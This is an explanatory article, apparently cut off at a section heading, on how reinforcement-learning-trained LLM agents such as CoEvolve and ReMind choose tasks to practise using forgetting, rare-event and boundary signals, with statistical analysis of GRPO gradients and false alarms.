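# How LLM agents use forgetting, rare events and borderline results to choose what to practise

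## How an LLM agent improves on tasks it collects itself

An LLM agent is a large language model that acts in an environment over several steps, for example by searching a website, moving files or operating an app. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, a checker determines whether it succeeded, and an update to the model's weights makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. This method needs a steady supply of tasks, and useful ones get scarcer as training goes on, since an agent learns little from a task it always solves or never solves. Some recent systems use the agent's own results to choose which tasks to write next. They look for tasks the agent used to solve but now fails, events it has rarely encountered, and tasks it solves only on some attempts.

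### From a request to a reward

*CoEvolve* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes an example task from a simulated version of the music service Spotify. The user wants the agent to like every song in the current queue that the user hasn't already liked. The solution takes eleven steps. The agent looks up which apps exist, fetches the user's password from a helper app and logs in. It reads the documentation for the function that returns the queue, calls that function, and does the same for the list of liked songs. Then it works out which queued songs aren't on that list, likes them and reports that it has finished.

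The environment here is the simulation, which consists of the apps, their functions and the data behind them. In the notation of *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), the environment has a state sₜ at step t, which in the example includes every queue, playlist and password. The agent sees only an observation oₜ, such as the text that a function call returns, and responds with an action aₜ. Some actions are plain text and leave the state unchanged. Others call a tool, which may fetch information or change something, and the environment then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁. A model that learns to answer single prompts faces a much simpler problem, because its episode ends after one response. The Spotify agent has to find out which songs the user likes before it can act on them, and an early mistake can make later steps fail.

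A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. In CoEvolve's Spotify environment, a rollout is limited to 30 steps, and an agent that exceeds the limit fails. A verifier, which may be a program or another model, decides whether the rollout succeeded. For the Spotify task, a program could compare the user's liked songs before and after the rollout. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Zhang and colleagues' general scheme also allows smaller rewards for partial progress, but CoEvolve gives none, so an agent that misses only the last song in the queue gets the same 0 as an agent that never logs in.

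### What GRPO does with eight rollouts

A reward of 1 is more informative on a hard task, where it marks a rollout worth imitating, than on an easy task, where it is expected. To judge a reward, older methods train a second model, often as large as the agent, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which replaces the second model's prediction with the agent's average reward over several attempts at the same task.

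CoEvolve uses groups of eight. The agent produces eight rollouts of one task, with some randomness in its choices so that they differ, and the verifier gives each a reward Rᵢ of 0 or 1. The training program computes the mean μ of the eight rewards and their standard deviation σ, a measure of how much they disagree. It then gives each rollout an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

With rewards of 0 and 1, σ equals √(μ(1 − μ)). If four of the eight rollouts succeed, μ is 0.5 and σ is 0.5, so each success gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each failure gets −1. If only one succeeds, μ is 0.125 and σ is about 0.33, so the success gets about +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38.

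| Successes out of 8 | μ | σ | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Finally, the program updates the model's weights to make the words and tool calls in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits the size of each update. Every token the agent wrote in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a successful rollout gets as much credit as the call that solved the task. GRPO relies on many comparisons to average out these errors in credit.

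The agent does not learn the most from a lone success, even though its value is +2.65, because only one rollout in the group has that value. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the update from one group, before clipping, equals σ times the difference between the average direction of the successes and that of the failures. σ is 0.5 for an even split and 0.33 for one success in eight.

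When all eight rollouts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Training programs usually add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The task then gives no reward gradient, so its results provide no direction for changing the weights. GRPO's objective also penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, which can still move the weights a little, but this penalty contains no information about how to solve the task.

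Groups of rollouts that all succeed or all fail, and so yield no gradient, are common. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, eight independent rollouts will all agree with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is under 1 percent at p = 0.5, 43 percent at p = 0.9 and 66 percent at p = 0.05. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44 percent of groups of eight would yield no gradient. That figure depends on the problems and the model that produced the solve rates, so it could be higher or lower for a set of agent tasks. Eight failures do not prove that the agent cannot solve a task, because an agent with a 5 percent success rate will usually fail all eight attempts.

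The loss of training signal grows as the agent improves, because more tasks reach eight successes out of eight. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training language models to reason, addresses this by sampling extra tasks and discarding groups with unanimous results until the batch is full. This keeps each update informative, but the discarded rollouts waste substantial computation when each may involve thirty calls to an environment. The method also works only while some tasks still produce mixed results. Once the agent has mastered most of the set, it needs new tasks.

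### Where the tasks come from

An expert can carry out tasks in the environment, and the agent can learn from the recordings. Yang and colleagues estimate that each recording takes an expert several minutes or more. The recordings also cover only the situations the experts encountered, so a web agent that has learned to press "Book Now" may fail when the button reads "Reserve Now". However, a demonstration contains a correct solution, so the agent can learn from it even if it would never have found that solution itself. Reinforcement learning does not require a solution, but it does require a verifier and at least an occasional success.

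A language model can also write the tasks. In *AgentEvolver* (2025), Zhai, Tao and colleagues send a model into an unfamiliar environment with a short description of what it contains. The model tries many things, then follows up the promising ones. Afterwards, a language model reads the record of actions and results and writes requests that those actions would satisfy, with a reference solution for each. The system runs the solutions in the environment and drops the tasks whose solutions fail. Because the exploration comes before the request, the system can have a solution to a task that the agent cannot yet solve. A language model judge later scores the agent's rollouts against that solution.

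This takes few resources and can cover a wide range of tasks. According to Yang and colleagues, the weakness of such pipelines is that the agent's performance does not influence the exploration. The task set stays fixed while the agent changes, so it may hold hundreds of tasks on skills the agent mastered early and very few on the one operation it keeps getting wrong.

Targeted collection, which means choosing new training data according to the agent's own recent results, is meant to fix this problem. As old weaknesses disappear, tasks for new ones are added to the training set. However, the method relies on the agent's results as a guide, and Yang and colleagues concede that the signals drawn from its rollouts may be noisy or incomplete early in training, when the agent does little right.

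### Two meanings of exploration

In reinforcement learning, "exploration" can mean two things. Within a task, it means trying different actions. For example, the Spotify agent might fetch the liked songs before the queue, or search for a function it has not used. In GRPO, this kind of exploration comes from the randomness in the eight rollouts. Across tasks, exploration means choosing which tasks to attempt and which parts of the environment to visit.

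AgentEvolver, by Zhai and colleagues, uses separate parts to improve attempts at a given task and to find new tasks. The first places written lessons from earlier rollouts in the agent's prompt, and the second explores the environment for material for new tasks. Neither can replace the other. When all eight attempts at a task fail, more varied attempts may produce one success and so restore a gradient. But varying its attempts at tasks about Spotify queues won't teach an agent to split a restaurant bill in another app. The forgetting, rare-event and boundary signals all inform which tasks the agent practises and where it explores.

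Practice of this kind changes the model's weights, but some agents improve while their weights stay fixed. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe an agent as a model plus a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Agents with fixed weights can improve by editing the scaffold, for instance by saving a routine that worked as a reusable skill or by rewriting their own instructions. Ren and colleagues judge that scaffold changes are faster and easier to undo, while weight changes are more stable.

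### CoEvolve in outline

CoEvolve puts the three signals into one training loop. Its developers work at AMAP, a unit of the Chinese company Alibaba; they released the paper in April 2026, and Yang and colleagues presented it at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July. The system marks rollouts for any of these reasons:

- A forgetting signal means that the agent now fails a task it solved recently.
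- A rare-event signal means that the rollout contains a pattern of actions that has seldom occurred in training.
- A boundary signal means that the rollouts of one task by the same agent include both successes and failures.

More than one signal can mark the same rollout. With rewards of 0 and 1, the boundary signal selects exactly the groups that give GRPO a gradient. The forgetting and rare-event signals can also select groups that don't. For example, if an agent previously solved a task but now fails all eight attempts, GRPO gets no gradient, but comparing those failures with the earlier success still shows a regression.

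Training starts from about 100 tasks that a language model wrote after exploring the environment without guidance. The agent practises on them with GRPO, in batches of 32. Every ten updates, the system gathers the marked rollouts and hands them to an explorer model. That model reads the full record of a rollout and summarises what went wrong or was unstable. It then returns to the environment to try related actions in several separate multi-step runs, a stage called re-exploration. A language model turns the recorded actions and results into new tasks, each with a request and a proposed solution. The system tests these tasks in the environment, adds those that pass to the training set, and resumes practice. A full run lasts 120 updates.

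Yang and colleagues describe the loop as free of human supervision, and no person writes or labels tasks in it, but the agent has help from a stronger model. The default explorer is Qwen3-Max, while the agents in training are open models from the same Alibaba family, Qwen, with between 4 and 30 billion parameters. The agent's results determine where the explorer looks, and the explorer's ability affects what it finds. Any gain could come from either, so a fair test has to hold the explorer fixed and vary only the signals.

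### AppWorld and BFCL

Yang and colleagues' main tests use two benchmarks, one of which is AppWorld, which includes the Spotify task. *ProST* (2025) lists AppWorld's nine simulated apps, including Amazon, Gmail, Venmo and a file system. An agent operates them by writing code that can call 457 functions. *Position* (2026) also lists two helper apps, one for documentation and one that acts for the user, and describes the data as the digital lives of about 100 fictitious people with relatives and roommates. A typical task involves one or two apps and nearly ten function calls.

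The benchmark has 750 tasks, grouped into 250 scenarios of three tasks each. Of these tasks, 105 are for training and 60 for validation. The normal test set has 168 tasks, and the challenge set has 417 that require apps absent from the training tasks. Task Goal Completion (TGC) is the percentage of tasks that the agent completes. Scenario Goal Completion (SGC) is the percentage of scenarios in which it completes every task. An agent that completes two of the three tasks in every scenario has a TGC of 67 and an SGC of 0. On the normal test set, each task accounts for about 0.6 points of TGC, so a gap of one or two points between training methods is a difference of only two or three tasks.

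The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), by Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right inputs. CoEvolve uses the base category from the multi-turn part of version 3, in which the user makes a series of requests and later ones build on what the agent has already done. *Write, Execute, Refine* (2026) uses the same category in version 4 and reports 200 tasks, split evenly among a file system, vehicle controls, a trading account and travel booking, so each task is worth half a percentage point.

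A BFCL task counts as solved only if every turn passes. According to *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026), the scorer runs a reference solution beside the agent's, compares the states of the two simulated worlds, and checks that the agent obtained the information that the reference calls returned. An agent that writes a value in another notation, or finishes a piece of work one turn earlier than the reference does, fails the whole task even if the user would have been satisfied. A score of 60 thus means that the agent completed 60 percent of the conversations without a departure from the reference that the scorer detects.

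## Forgetting: detecting lost skills and practising them again

CoEvolve's forgetting signal builds on research on image classifiers. Researchers already knew that a neural network trained on a new task tends to lose its ability to do an old one, which they call catastrophic forgetting. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) found that even when a network trains on a single, unchanging task, it starts to misclassify some examples it had classified correctly, and that this is common on harder data.

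### Forgetting events in image classifiers

Toneva and colleagues define a forgetting event as a point in training when a classifier goes from labelling an image correctly to labelling it incorrectly. A learning event is the reverse. An image is unforgettable if the classifier learns it and never gets it wrong again.

Checking every image after every update would take too much computation, so the algorithm checks an image only when it comes up in a training batch. It keeps two numbers for each image, the last result and a count of forgetting events, both starting at zero. When the image comes up, the algorithm adds one to the count if the last result was correct and the classifier's current answer is wrong. It then stores the new result and updates the classifier's weights. If the classifier forgets an image and relearns it before the image comes up again, the algorithm misses that event,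 so the counts are lower bounds.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 91.7 percent of the training images were unforgettable, meaning that in all five training runs the network learned them and never forgot them. The share was 75.3 percent for the same digits with their pixels scrambled in a fixed pattern, and 31.3 percent for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The other CIFAR-10 images tended to look unusual for their class, such as a truck against a brown background, and the network forgot mislabelled images most often.

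The counts were also stable across random seeds, with a correlation of 0.89 between runs. When Toneva and colleagues replaced the real updates with random ones of similar size, the network forgot an image at most twice, and usually not at all.

Toneva and colleagues trained a network on two sets of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images in turn, with 20 passes through one and then 20 through the other. When they split the images at random, accuracy slipped on whichever set the network wasn't training on. When they put the forgettable images in one set and the unforgettable ones in the other, training on the unforgettable set made accuracy on the forgettable images fall much more, while accuracy on the unforgettable images held up well during training on the forgettable set. Practising forgettable examples thus seems to help a network retain unforgettable ones, with little benefit in the other direction.

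A switch from success to failure is much weaker evidence of forgetting in an agent than in a classifier. An agent samples its actions at random, so it can solve a task and then fail it with the same weights. A classifier picks its top-scoring label, which hardly changes for a given image until the weights do.

### Teachers that follow the learning curve

Other researchers had already used declining performance to choose training tasks. In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017), a "teacher" program repeatedly picks a task from a fixed set. The "student", the model in training, practises the task and returns a score. The teacher tries to pick tasks on which practice is currently changing the student's performance.

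In one version, the teacher stores the last K scores for each task and fits a straight line through them. The slope r of that line feeds a running average for the task:

Q ← αr + (1 − α)Q

The constant α sets how quickly old slopes lose their influence. The teacher usually picks the task whose Q has the largest absolute value, but occasionally picks one at random. Because of the absolute value, a task whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.7 gets the same priority as one whose score rises from 0.2 to 0.4. A task with a flat curve gets little practice, whether the student always solves it or never does.

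Matiisen and colleagues tested this on adding nine-digit numbers, with additions of shorter numbers as the tasks. Using the absolute value improved almost every version of the teacher, which they take as evidence that it counters forgetting. The best versions beat the best hand-made curriculum. But when the lengths of the two numbers could vary separately, picking tasks uniformly at random did almost as well. In a Minecraft maze, the teacher matched a hand-made curriculum, while a student trained only on the final task made no progress. Each result is an average of three runs.

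The slope of a student's scores is hard to estimate when the scores are noisy, so a teacher that relies on it can misallocate practice. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) describes a run in which such a teacher spent 66 percent of early training on tasks that were still too hard, and later spent 90 percent on tasks that the student had already learned. However, following progress helps after a large loss of skill. *TeachMyAgent* (2021) includes a test that resets a simulated walking robot during training, so that it loses every gait it has learned. The robot recovered quickly under a teacher that favours tasks with high absolute progress, but never recovered under two teachers that do not use progress in this way. One of those two kept proposing tasks that suited the robot before the reset.

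### Why a mastered task can decay under GRPO

A task is mastered if every sampled rollout succeeded when the training program last checked it. Under GRPO, a mastered task gives no reward gradient. The model can still forget how to do it, because all tasks share the same weights and training on other tasks with mixed results keeps changing them.

Suppose an agent has mastered a task that requires it to look up the user's liked songs first. On many other tasks, rollouts that skip such look-ups succeed just as often and run out of steps less often, so the updates favour skipping them. The agent's success rate on the mastered task starts to fall, and training on that task can't correct this until a rollout fails. Once some rollouts succeed and others fail, GRPO can restore the success rate without any special mechanism, but only if the training program draws the task before the rate reaches zero.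 GRPO's penalty for drift doesn't help much, because it usually pulls the model towards its state before training, when it may not have been able to solve the task.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, measured how often solved problems are lost in this way. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 4,000 mathematics problems with GRPO and saved eight checkpoints during training. Each checkpoint always chose its most likely next word, which removes most of the sampling noise. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, at least one checkpoint solved 58.7 percent of the problems, but the final one solved only 39.7 percent. The model therefore solved 19 percent of the problems at some point during training but failed them at the end.

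Such figures overstate the loss of skill, because a lucky success counts as much as a reliable one. The problem is worst on multiple-choice tests. Li and colleagues found that 40.9 percent of the questions on GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question, went from right to wrong. A model that guessed independently at all eight checkpoints would go from right to wrong on 65 percent of the questions.

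*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) corrects for guessing when multiple-choice tests are used to compare a model before and after training. The correction uses the accuracy before training, a, the accuracy after it, b, and the number of options per question, k. A guessing model gets about one question right for every k − 1 it gets wrong, so lucky answers make up about (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the test before training. Multiplying this by the share of wrong answers after training, 1 − b, gives the share of questions expected to change from right to wrong by chance. For a model that scores 60 percent both times on four-option questions, this is 0.4/3 × 0.4, or about 5 percent. The correction subtracts this from the observed share of questions that changed from right to wrong. A forgetting signal for agents needs a similar baseline for chance losses.

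### The dispute over how much reinforcement learning forgets

Researchers disagree about how serious forgetting is in reinforcement learning. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models on following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested them on tasks outside the training set. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy given answers, caused large drops on these tasks. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, improved the target task by a similar amount with no noticeable drop elsewhere. They attribute this to on-policy data, meaning answers that the model wrote itself during training. Removing the penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference in most of their tests. *RL's Razor* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, and reports that the amount of forgetting can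 be predicted from how far the model's answers on the new task have moved from the original model's.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that such studies used old or narrow tests, some of which the models may have seen before. They trained a vision-language model on five recent tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. With GRPO, average accuracy fell from 59.3 percent right after training on each task to 48.5 percent at the end of the sequence. Navigation accuracy ended at 15.3 percent, below the model's 20.8 percent before any training. Luo and colleagues also prove that how much the model's behaviour changes on old tasks limits how much it forgets. GRPO's penalty measures change on the current task, so it protects old tasks only if they resemble the current one.

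The two sides conflict less than their titles suggest. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the score fell from 62.8 to 40.3 percent under supervised fine-tuning, about twice the loss under GRPO. Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but it can still cause a lot when the tasks change sharply. Unlike both experiments, CoEvolve mixes tasks from one environment and keeps bringing old ones back.

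### CoEvolve's forgetting rule and its false alarms

In CoEvolve, Yang and colleagues adapt Toneva and colleagues' definition of forgetting to rollouts. For each task, or each type of task, CoEvolve keeps a window of the last W scores. It marks the current rollout with a forgetting signal if the rollout scores below 0.5 and the window contains a score of at least 0.5. With rewards of 0 and 1, this means a failure that follows a recent success.

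Since the agent's results are partly random, the rule also marks rollouts when nothing has changed. Suppose the agent solves a task with a constant probability p, and that the W earlier rollouts and the current one are independent. The chance that all W earlier rollouts failed is (1 − p)^W, so the chance that at least one succeeded is 1 − (1 − p)^W. The current rollout fails with probability 1 − p. The rule therefore raises a false alarm with probability

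(1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)^W)

Yang and colleagues do not list a value for W among their training settings, so the table gives the result for three values.

| Success rate p | W = 1 | W = 5 | W = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 21% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 37% | 79% |
| 0.3 | 21% | 58% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 48% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 10% | 10% |

A longer window makes the problem worse for hard tasks. With W = 20, an agent that has only ever solved a task one time in ten will appear to have forgotten it on 79 percent of its rollouts. A window that covers a type of task instead of a single task can also cause false alarms when the agent succeeds on an easy task and then fails a harder one of the same type.

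The rule works better for tasks that the agent used to solve reliably. If the success rate stays at 0.9, the rule marks 10 percent of rollouts. If the rate drops to 0.3, the rule marks about 70 percent. A mark on such a task is fairly good evidence that the agent has lost the skill, but a mark means very little on a task that the agent has always found hard.

Averaging would remove many of the false alarms without extra rollouts, since GRPO already produces eight per task. If the score is the share of the eight rollouts that succeed, and the window holds the five previous shares, the false-alarm rate falls from 37 to 2.5 percent at p = 0.1, and from 10 to less than 0.1 percent at p = 0.9. A real drop from 0.9 to 0.3 would still trigger the rule 81 percent of the time. False alarms would remain a problem only for tasks near p = 0.5, where the rate would be 36 percent.

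A false alarm can still select a task worth practising, such as one the agent solves half the time, and the boundary signal would select that task anyway. But the explorer model then gets the instructions for forgetting signals, which wrongly describe the agent as having once succeeded at this kind of task and now failing. The overlap between the two signals also makes it hard to tell what the forgetting signal adds in ablation tests that remove one signal at a time.

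### ReMind: reviewing mastered tasks

In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) use several rollouts per task to track forgetting, and bring mastered tasks back for review. They tested their method, ReMind, mainly on questions about images. Each rollout is a single response, with no tools or environment. Skills decay under GRPO for the same reasons as in an agent, but the size of the effects may differ.

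Qin and colleagues estimate a task's success rate as the share of its K rollouts that succeed, with K usually eight, and count the task as mastered if all K succeed. If Mₜ is the set of tasks mastered at step t, the retention rate after a further Δ steps is

Retention = |Mₜ ∩ Mₜ₊Δ| / |Mₜ|

For example, if the model has mastered 200 tasks at step 100 and 170 of those still pass at step 150, retention is 85 percent and the other 30 tasks have regressed. Measuring this takes no extra rollouts for tasks already in a training batch.

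During ordinary GRPO training, validation accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, while the number of questions the model had once solved but now got wrong kept rising. Qin and colleagues conclude that new losses were increasingly offsetting new gains. But part of the rise is automatic, because a question joins the "once solved" group after a single success and never leaves it, so unstable questions accumulate there even if their success rates stay constant.

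To test whether review helps, Qin and colleagues trained two copies of a model from the same checkpoint. One copy reviewed a set of mastered tasks immediately, and the other reviewed them after a 20-step delay. They counted a task as retained only if all 16 rollouts succeeded. Retention was lower in the delayed copy for most of the wait, and it improved once review began. They repeated this with delays of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps, and the retention gap between the copies at the end of the wait grew with the delay.

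ReMind turns this into a queue:

1. When all eight rollouts of a new task succeed, the program adds the task to the queue with a probability of 25 percent.
2. At every fifth training step, tasks from the front of the queue replace up to 10 percent of the batch. With a batch of 256, that is 25 tasks.
3. The model attempts these tasks afresh, and GRPO treats them like any others.
4. A task leaves the queue if all eight rollouts succeed, and goes to the back of the queue if any fails.

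The queue stores only task names, not old answers. Reviews make up about 2 percent of training tasks and replace new tasks, so the number of rollouts stays the same.

### How much review helps

Qin and colleagues compared ReMind with GRPO and several alternatives on eight image-and-text benchmarks, all starting from the same model with 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 57.88 |
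| GRPO | 60.25 |
| GRPO with replay of stored rollouts (best of three methods) | 62.02 |
| GRPO with random review of mastered tasks | 62.40 |
| GRPO with random review of any earlier task | 62.92 |
| GRPO with ReMind | 64.06 |

ReMind scored 3.81 points higher than GRPO, a larger gain than GRPO made over the untrained model. The gain varied by benchmark, with nearly 10 points on a mathematics one and 0.1 on a general one. ReMind also raised the score of DAPO, the method that discards unanimous groups, from 61.02 to 64.46.

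However, most of the gain does not depend on detecting forgetting. Reviewing earlier tasks at random produced 2.67 of the 3.81 points, or 70 percent. Restricting random review to mastered tasks did slightly worse, so mastery alone is not a useful guide to what to review. ReMind's queue, which keeps bringing back tasks the agent fails on review, beat random review by 1.14 points. About two fifths of that lead came from one benchmark, ZeroBench.

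The 1.14-point lead is probably real, but the evidence is thin, because Qin and colleagues report only one run each for GRPO and the random reviews. Three further runs of ReMind averaged between 64.16 and 64.21, but this close agreement is partly luck, since their scores on single benchmarks differed by up to 2.4 points. If the benchmarks varied independently, the averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. The lead is still much larger than that, provided the other methods vary by a similar amount.

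The average score was highest, at 64.06, when reviews made up 2 percent of training tasks. It was 62.98 at 1 percent, 63.19 at 4 percent and 62.83 at 10 percent. Qin and colleagues suggest that larger amounts of review crowd out new tasks. A stricter test of mastery, which required the model to succeed on 16 out of 16 rollouts, raised the score slightly to 64.66 but doubled the number of rollouts per task.

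### Sampling noise in the reviews

Qin and colleagues report that 269 of 1,275 reviews, or 21 percent, produced both correct and incorrect answers, which they describe as partial regression from mastery. But we would expect about the same figure if nothing had regressed. A model with a constant success rate of 0.97 gets all eight rollouts in a review right with probability 0.97⁸, or 78 percent, so the other 22 percent of its reviews would contain at least one failure.

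Selection makes such results more likely because tasks enter the queue after a perfect result, and some perfect results are lucky. A task with a success rate of 0.9 has a 43 percent chance of passing its first check and then a 57 percent chance of failing the next. As an extreme case, suppose success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only 9 in 17 of the tasks that passed the first check would pass a second, so 47 percent would appear to have regressed even if the model had not changed. The observed 21 percent is well below this, which suggests that most tasks in the queue had success rates close to 1.

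A single failure is especially weak evidence of a lost skill. Suppose an agent succeeds in all eight of its earlier attempts at a task and in seven of eight later ones. If its success rate is constant, the one failure is equally likely to fall in either group. If the agent instead fails four of the later attempts, the chance that all four failures would fall in that group at a constant success rate is only about 4 percent. ReMind treats both results as regression.

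The counts are also evidence against severe loss. Of the 1,275 reviews of mastered tasks, 1,006 had eight successes out of eight, the other 269 had mixed results, and none had eight failures. Of the tasks that passed, 65 had failed an earlier review, but this doesn't show that review repaired them, because a task with a constant success rate of 0.97 that fails one review still has a 78 percent chance of passing the next.

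### Which results still show loss and repair

Several of Qin and colleagues' other results compare two models under the same test, so sampling noise affects both sides. The delayed-review experiment is the most convincing. Both copies began with the same weights and faced the same tasks and the same strict criterion, and noise alone would not make the gap in success rates grow with the delay. Practising mastered tasks clearly keeps success rates higher than leaving them alone, but it is less clear how much of the gap is loss in the delayed copy and how much is improvement in the other. The experiment also does not isolate the timing of review, because only one copy had practised the tasks before they were measured. A test of timing would give both copies the same amount of practice and compare them later.

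Qin and colleagues also tested 700 validation questions with 64 rollouts each, which gives much more precise success rates. After GRPO training, the model did worse than the original on 13 percent of the questions, although its average accuracy had risen from 27 to 49 percent. With ReMind, it did worse on 10 percent. Some of these declines are tiny, and a question that the original model solved once in 64 attempts can easily drop to zero by chance. But both methods were compared with the same original results on the same questions, and ReMind did better at most levels of difficulty. Among the 292 questions that the original model solved sometimes but at most half the time, the success rate fell to zero on 32 with GRPO and on 20 with ReMind. The model had not practised any of these questions, so the benefit of ReMind appears to extend beyond the tasks the model reviewed.

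The later audits are weaker evidence than they first appear. Qin and colleagues took the tasks that had left the review queue by step 200 and retested them at a later checkpoint. The ReMind model failed at least one of 16 rollouts on 11.5 percent of these tasks, compared with 15.3 percent for the GRPO model. For tasks that had left by step 260, the figures were 12.3 and 16.4 percent. Qin and colleagues describe this as a reduction of a quarter, but if every task had the same success rate, failure shares of 11.5 and 15.3 percent would correspond to per-rollout success rates of 99.2 and 99.0 percent. The selection also favours ReMind, because the ReMind model had passed each of these tasks at least twice, while the GRPO model may never have mastered some of them.

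These results support a modest amount of real forgetting and a real benefit from practice, but not the claim that a fifth of mastered tasks had been lost. Qin and colleagues also sent tasks that had passed back for further review, keeping the total amount of review the same. The average fell slightly to 63.78, which is consistent with most of those tasks being stable.

### Four ways to practise a lost skill

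The simplest remedy for a lost skill is to repeat the task with fresh rollouts, as ReMind does. These show what the current model does and test whether the loss is real. But repetition alone may not help with the most serious losses, where all eight rollouts fail. It also requires an environment that can be reset to the same starting point. In Qin and colleagues' test, waiting for ordinary training to return to the task worked less well. GRPO reached a validation accuracy of 49.7 percent after two passes through the data, compared with 53.9 percent for ReMind after one.

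A system can instead replay stored rollouts, which include a solution even when the agent can no longer find one. But an earlier version of the model wrote them, and the current one may be very unlikely to produce the same steps. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with supervised fine-tuning, training on correct answers from the original model caused considerable forgetting of other skills. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced the forgetting, which suggests that the age of the training data matters. In Qin and colleagues' comparison, three methods that replay stored rollouts scored between 61.16 and 62.02, all above plain GRPO but below ReMind. None of the three chooses rollouts according to whether the model has forgotten the task, so the comparison doesn't settle whether fresh rollouts are better for relearning forgotten tasks.

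Self-generated replay is a good way to protect broad abilities when the original training data is unavailable. Before training a model on something new, the system saves a copy and has it write text for the model to practise on. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model on four tasks in sequence, such as adding numbers and sorting digits. Each new task wiped out the earlier ones without replay, but the model forgot nothing when it replayed examples it had generated itself. They also trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write code in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Penalising changes to its predictions on self-generated text preserved almost all of its general knowledge.

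Using self-generated text to prevent forgetting has limits. Marek and colleagues found that small models trained on very large amounts of text had little spare capacity and could not learn new material without losing some of the old. Their experiments also used supervised fine-tuning, whereas an agent's skills depend on how an environment responds. A model writing on its own has to invent those responses. It might reproduce the general form of a Spotify function call but get the output wrong, so self-generated text is probably better at preserving general knowledge than a specific sequence of actions.

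Where suitable data exists, a system can mix it into training directly. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reasoning Gains* that training a vision-language model only on mathematics reduced its performance on a perception task by 7 percent. Their method, RECAP, adds general data and adjusts the weight of each training goal as training proceeds. The weight depends on how fast the loss (a measure of error) is falling and how much it fluctuates. With RECAP, performance on the perception task rose by 2 percent.

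However, RECAP's weighting detects forgetting poorly. Phan and colleagues divide the average loss in the previous window by the average loss in the current one, so a skill that is getting steadily worse has a ratio below 1 and tends to receive less weight. The fluctuation term offsets only part of this reduction. By contrast, Matiisen and colleagues' absolute value gives a declining task more practice. RECAP's protection therefore probably comes mostly from including the general data in the mix at all.

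When CoEvolve detects forgetting, it writes new variants of the task instead of using any of these methods. It instructs its explorer model to practise the same operations, try different parameters and connect the skill to related ones. If an agent has stopped checking which songs the user already likes, this might lead to new tasks about playlists or albums that need the same check. Variants make it harder for the agent to memorise one answer and can strengthen a skill in situations the original task did not cover. They also come with a solution that the system has tested.

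But writing variants takes the most work of any remedy and depends most on the signal being right. In ReMind, a false alarm leads to one more review of an existing task. In CoEvolve, it can lead the explorer to write several new tasks for a skill that the agent never lost, or never had. Success on a variant also doesn't prove that the agent can solve the original task again; only fresh rollouts of that task can show that. None of Yang and colleagues' ablations repeats the marked tasks unchanged, so it is unknown whether writing variants works better than practising the same tasks again.

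## Rare events: finding and sampling what the agent seldom meets

A forgetting signal can only mark a skill that the agent once had. Agents are also weak at things they never learned, often because those things rarely came up in training. To find these weaknesses, CoEvolve's rare-event signal counts patterns of actions and marks the uncommon ones. But uncommon actions, uncommon situations and dangerous situations are different, and a method that finds one kind can miss the others.

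### Rare for the agent, rare for users, or rare and costly

An agent that makes payments for its user might seldom check the transaction history before paying, even though many requests call for it. An expired card, by contrast, is rare in real use, affecting perhaps one request in a thousand. Paying the wrong person is both rare and costly. An error that loses $500 once in 1,000 tasks costs as much on average as one that loses $1 in every second task.

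Counting the agent's actions can reveal the missing check, provided the agent makes the check at least occasionally. It may not reveal the expired card, because expired cards will appear common if the training set contains many tasks about them. The wrong payment is even harder to detect, because the agent logs in, looks up the contact and sends the money just as it would for a correct one. Only the recipient differs, so counting function names cannot distinguish the two.

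CoEvolve can't identify which situations are rare in real use, because its tasks come from a simulation and it has no records of real requests. It also has no measure of harm to show which failures are serious. A rollout that empties the user's account gets a reward of 0, the same as one that fails to like a song.

### CoEvolve's 5 percent rule

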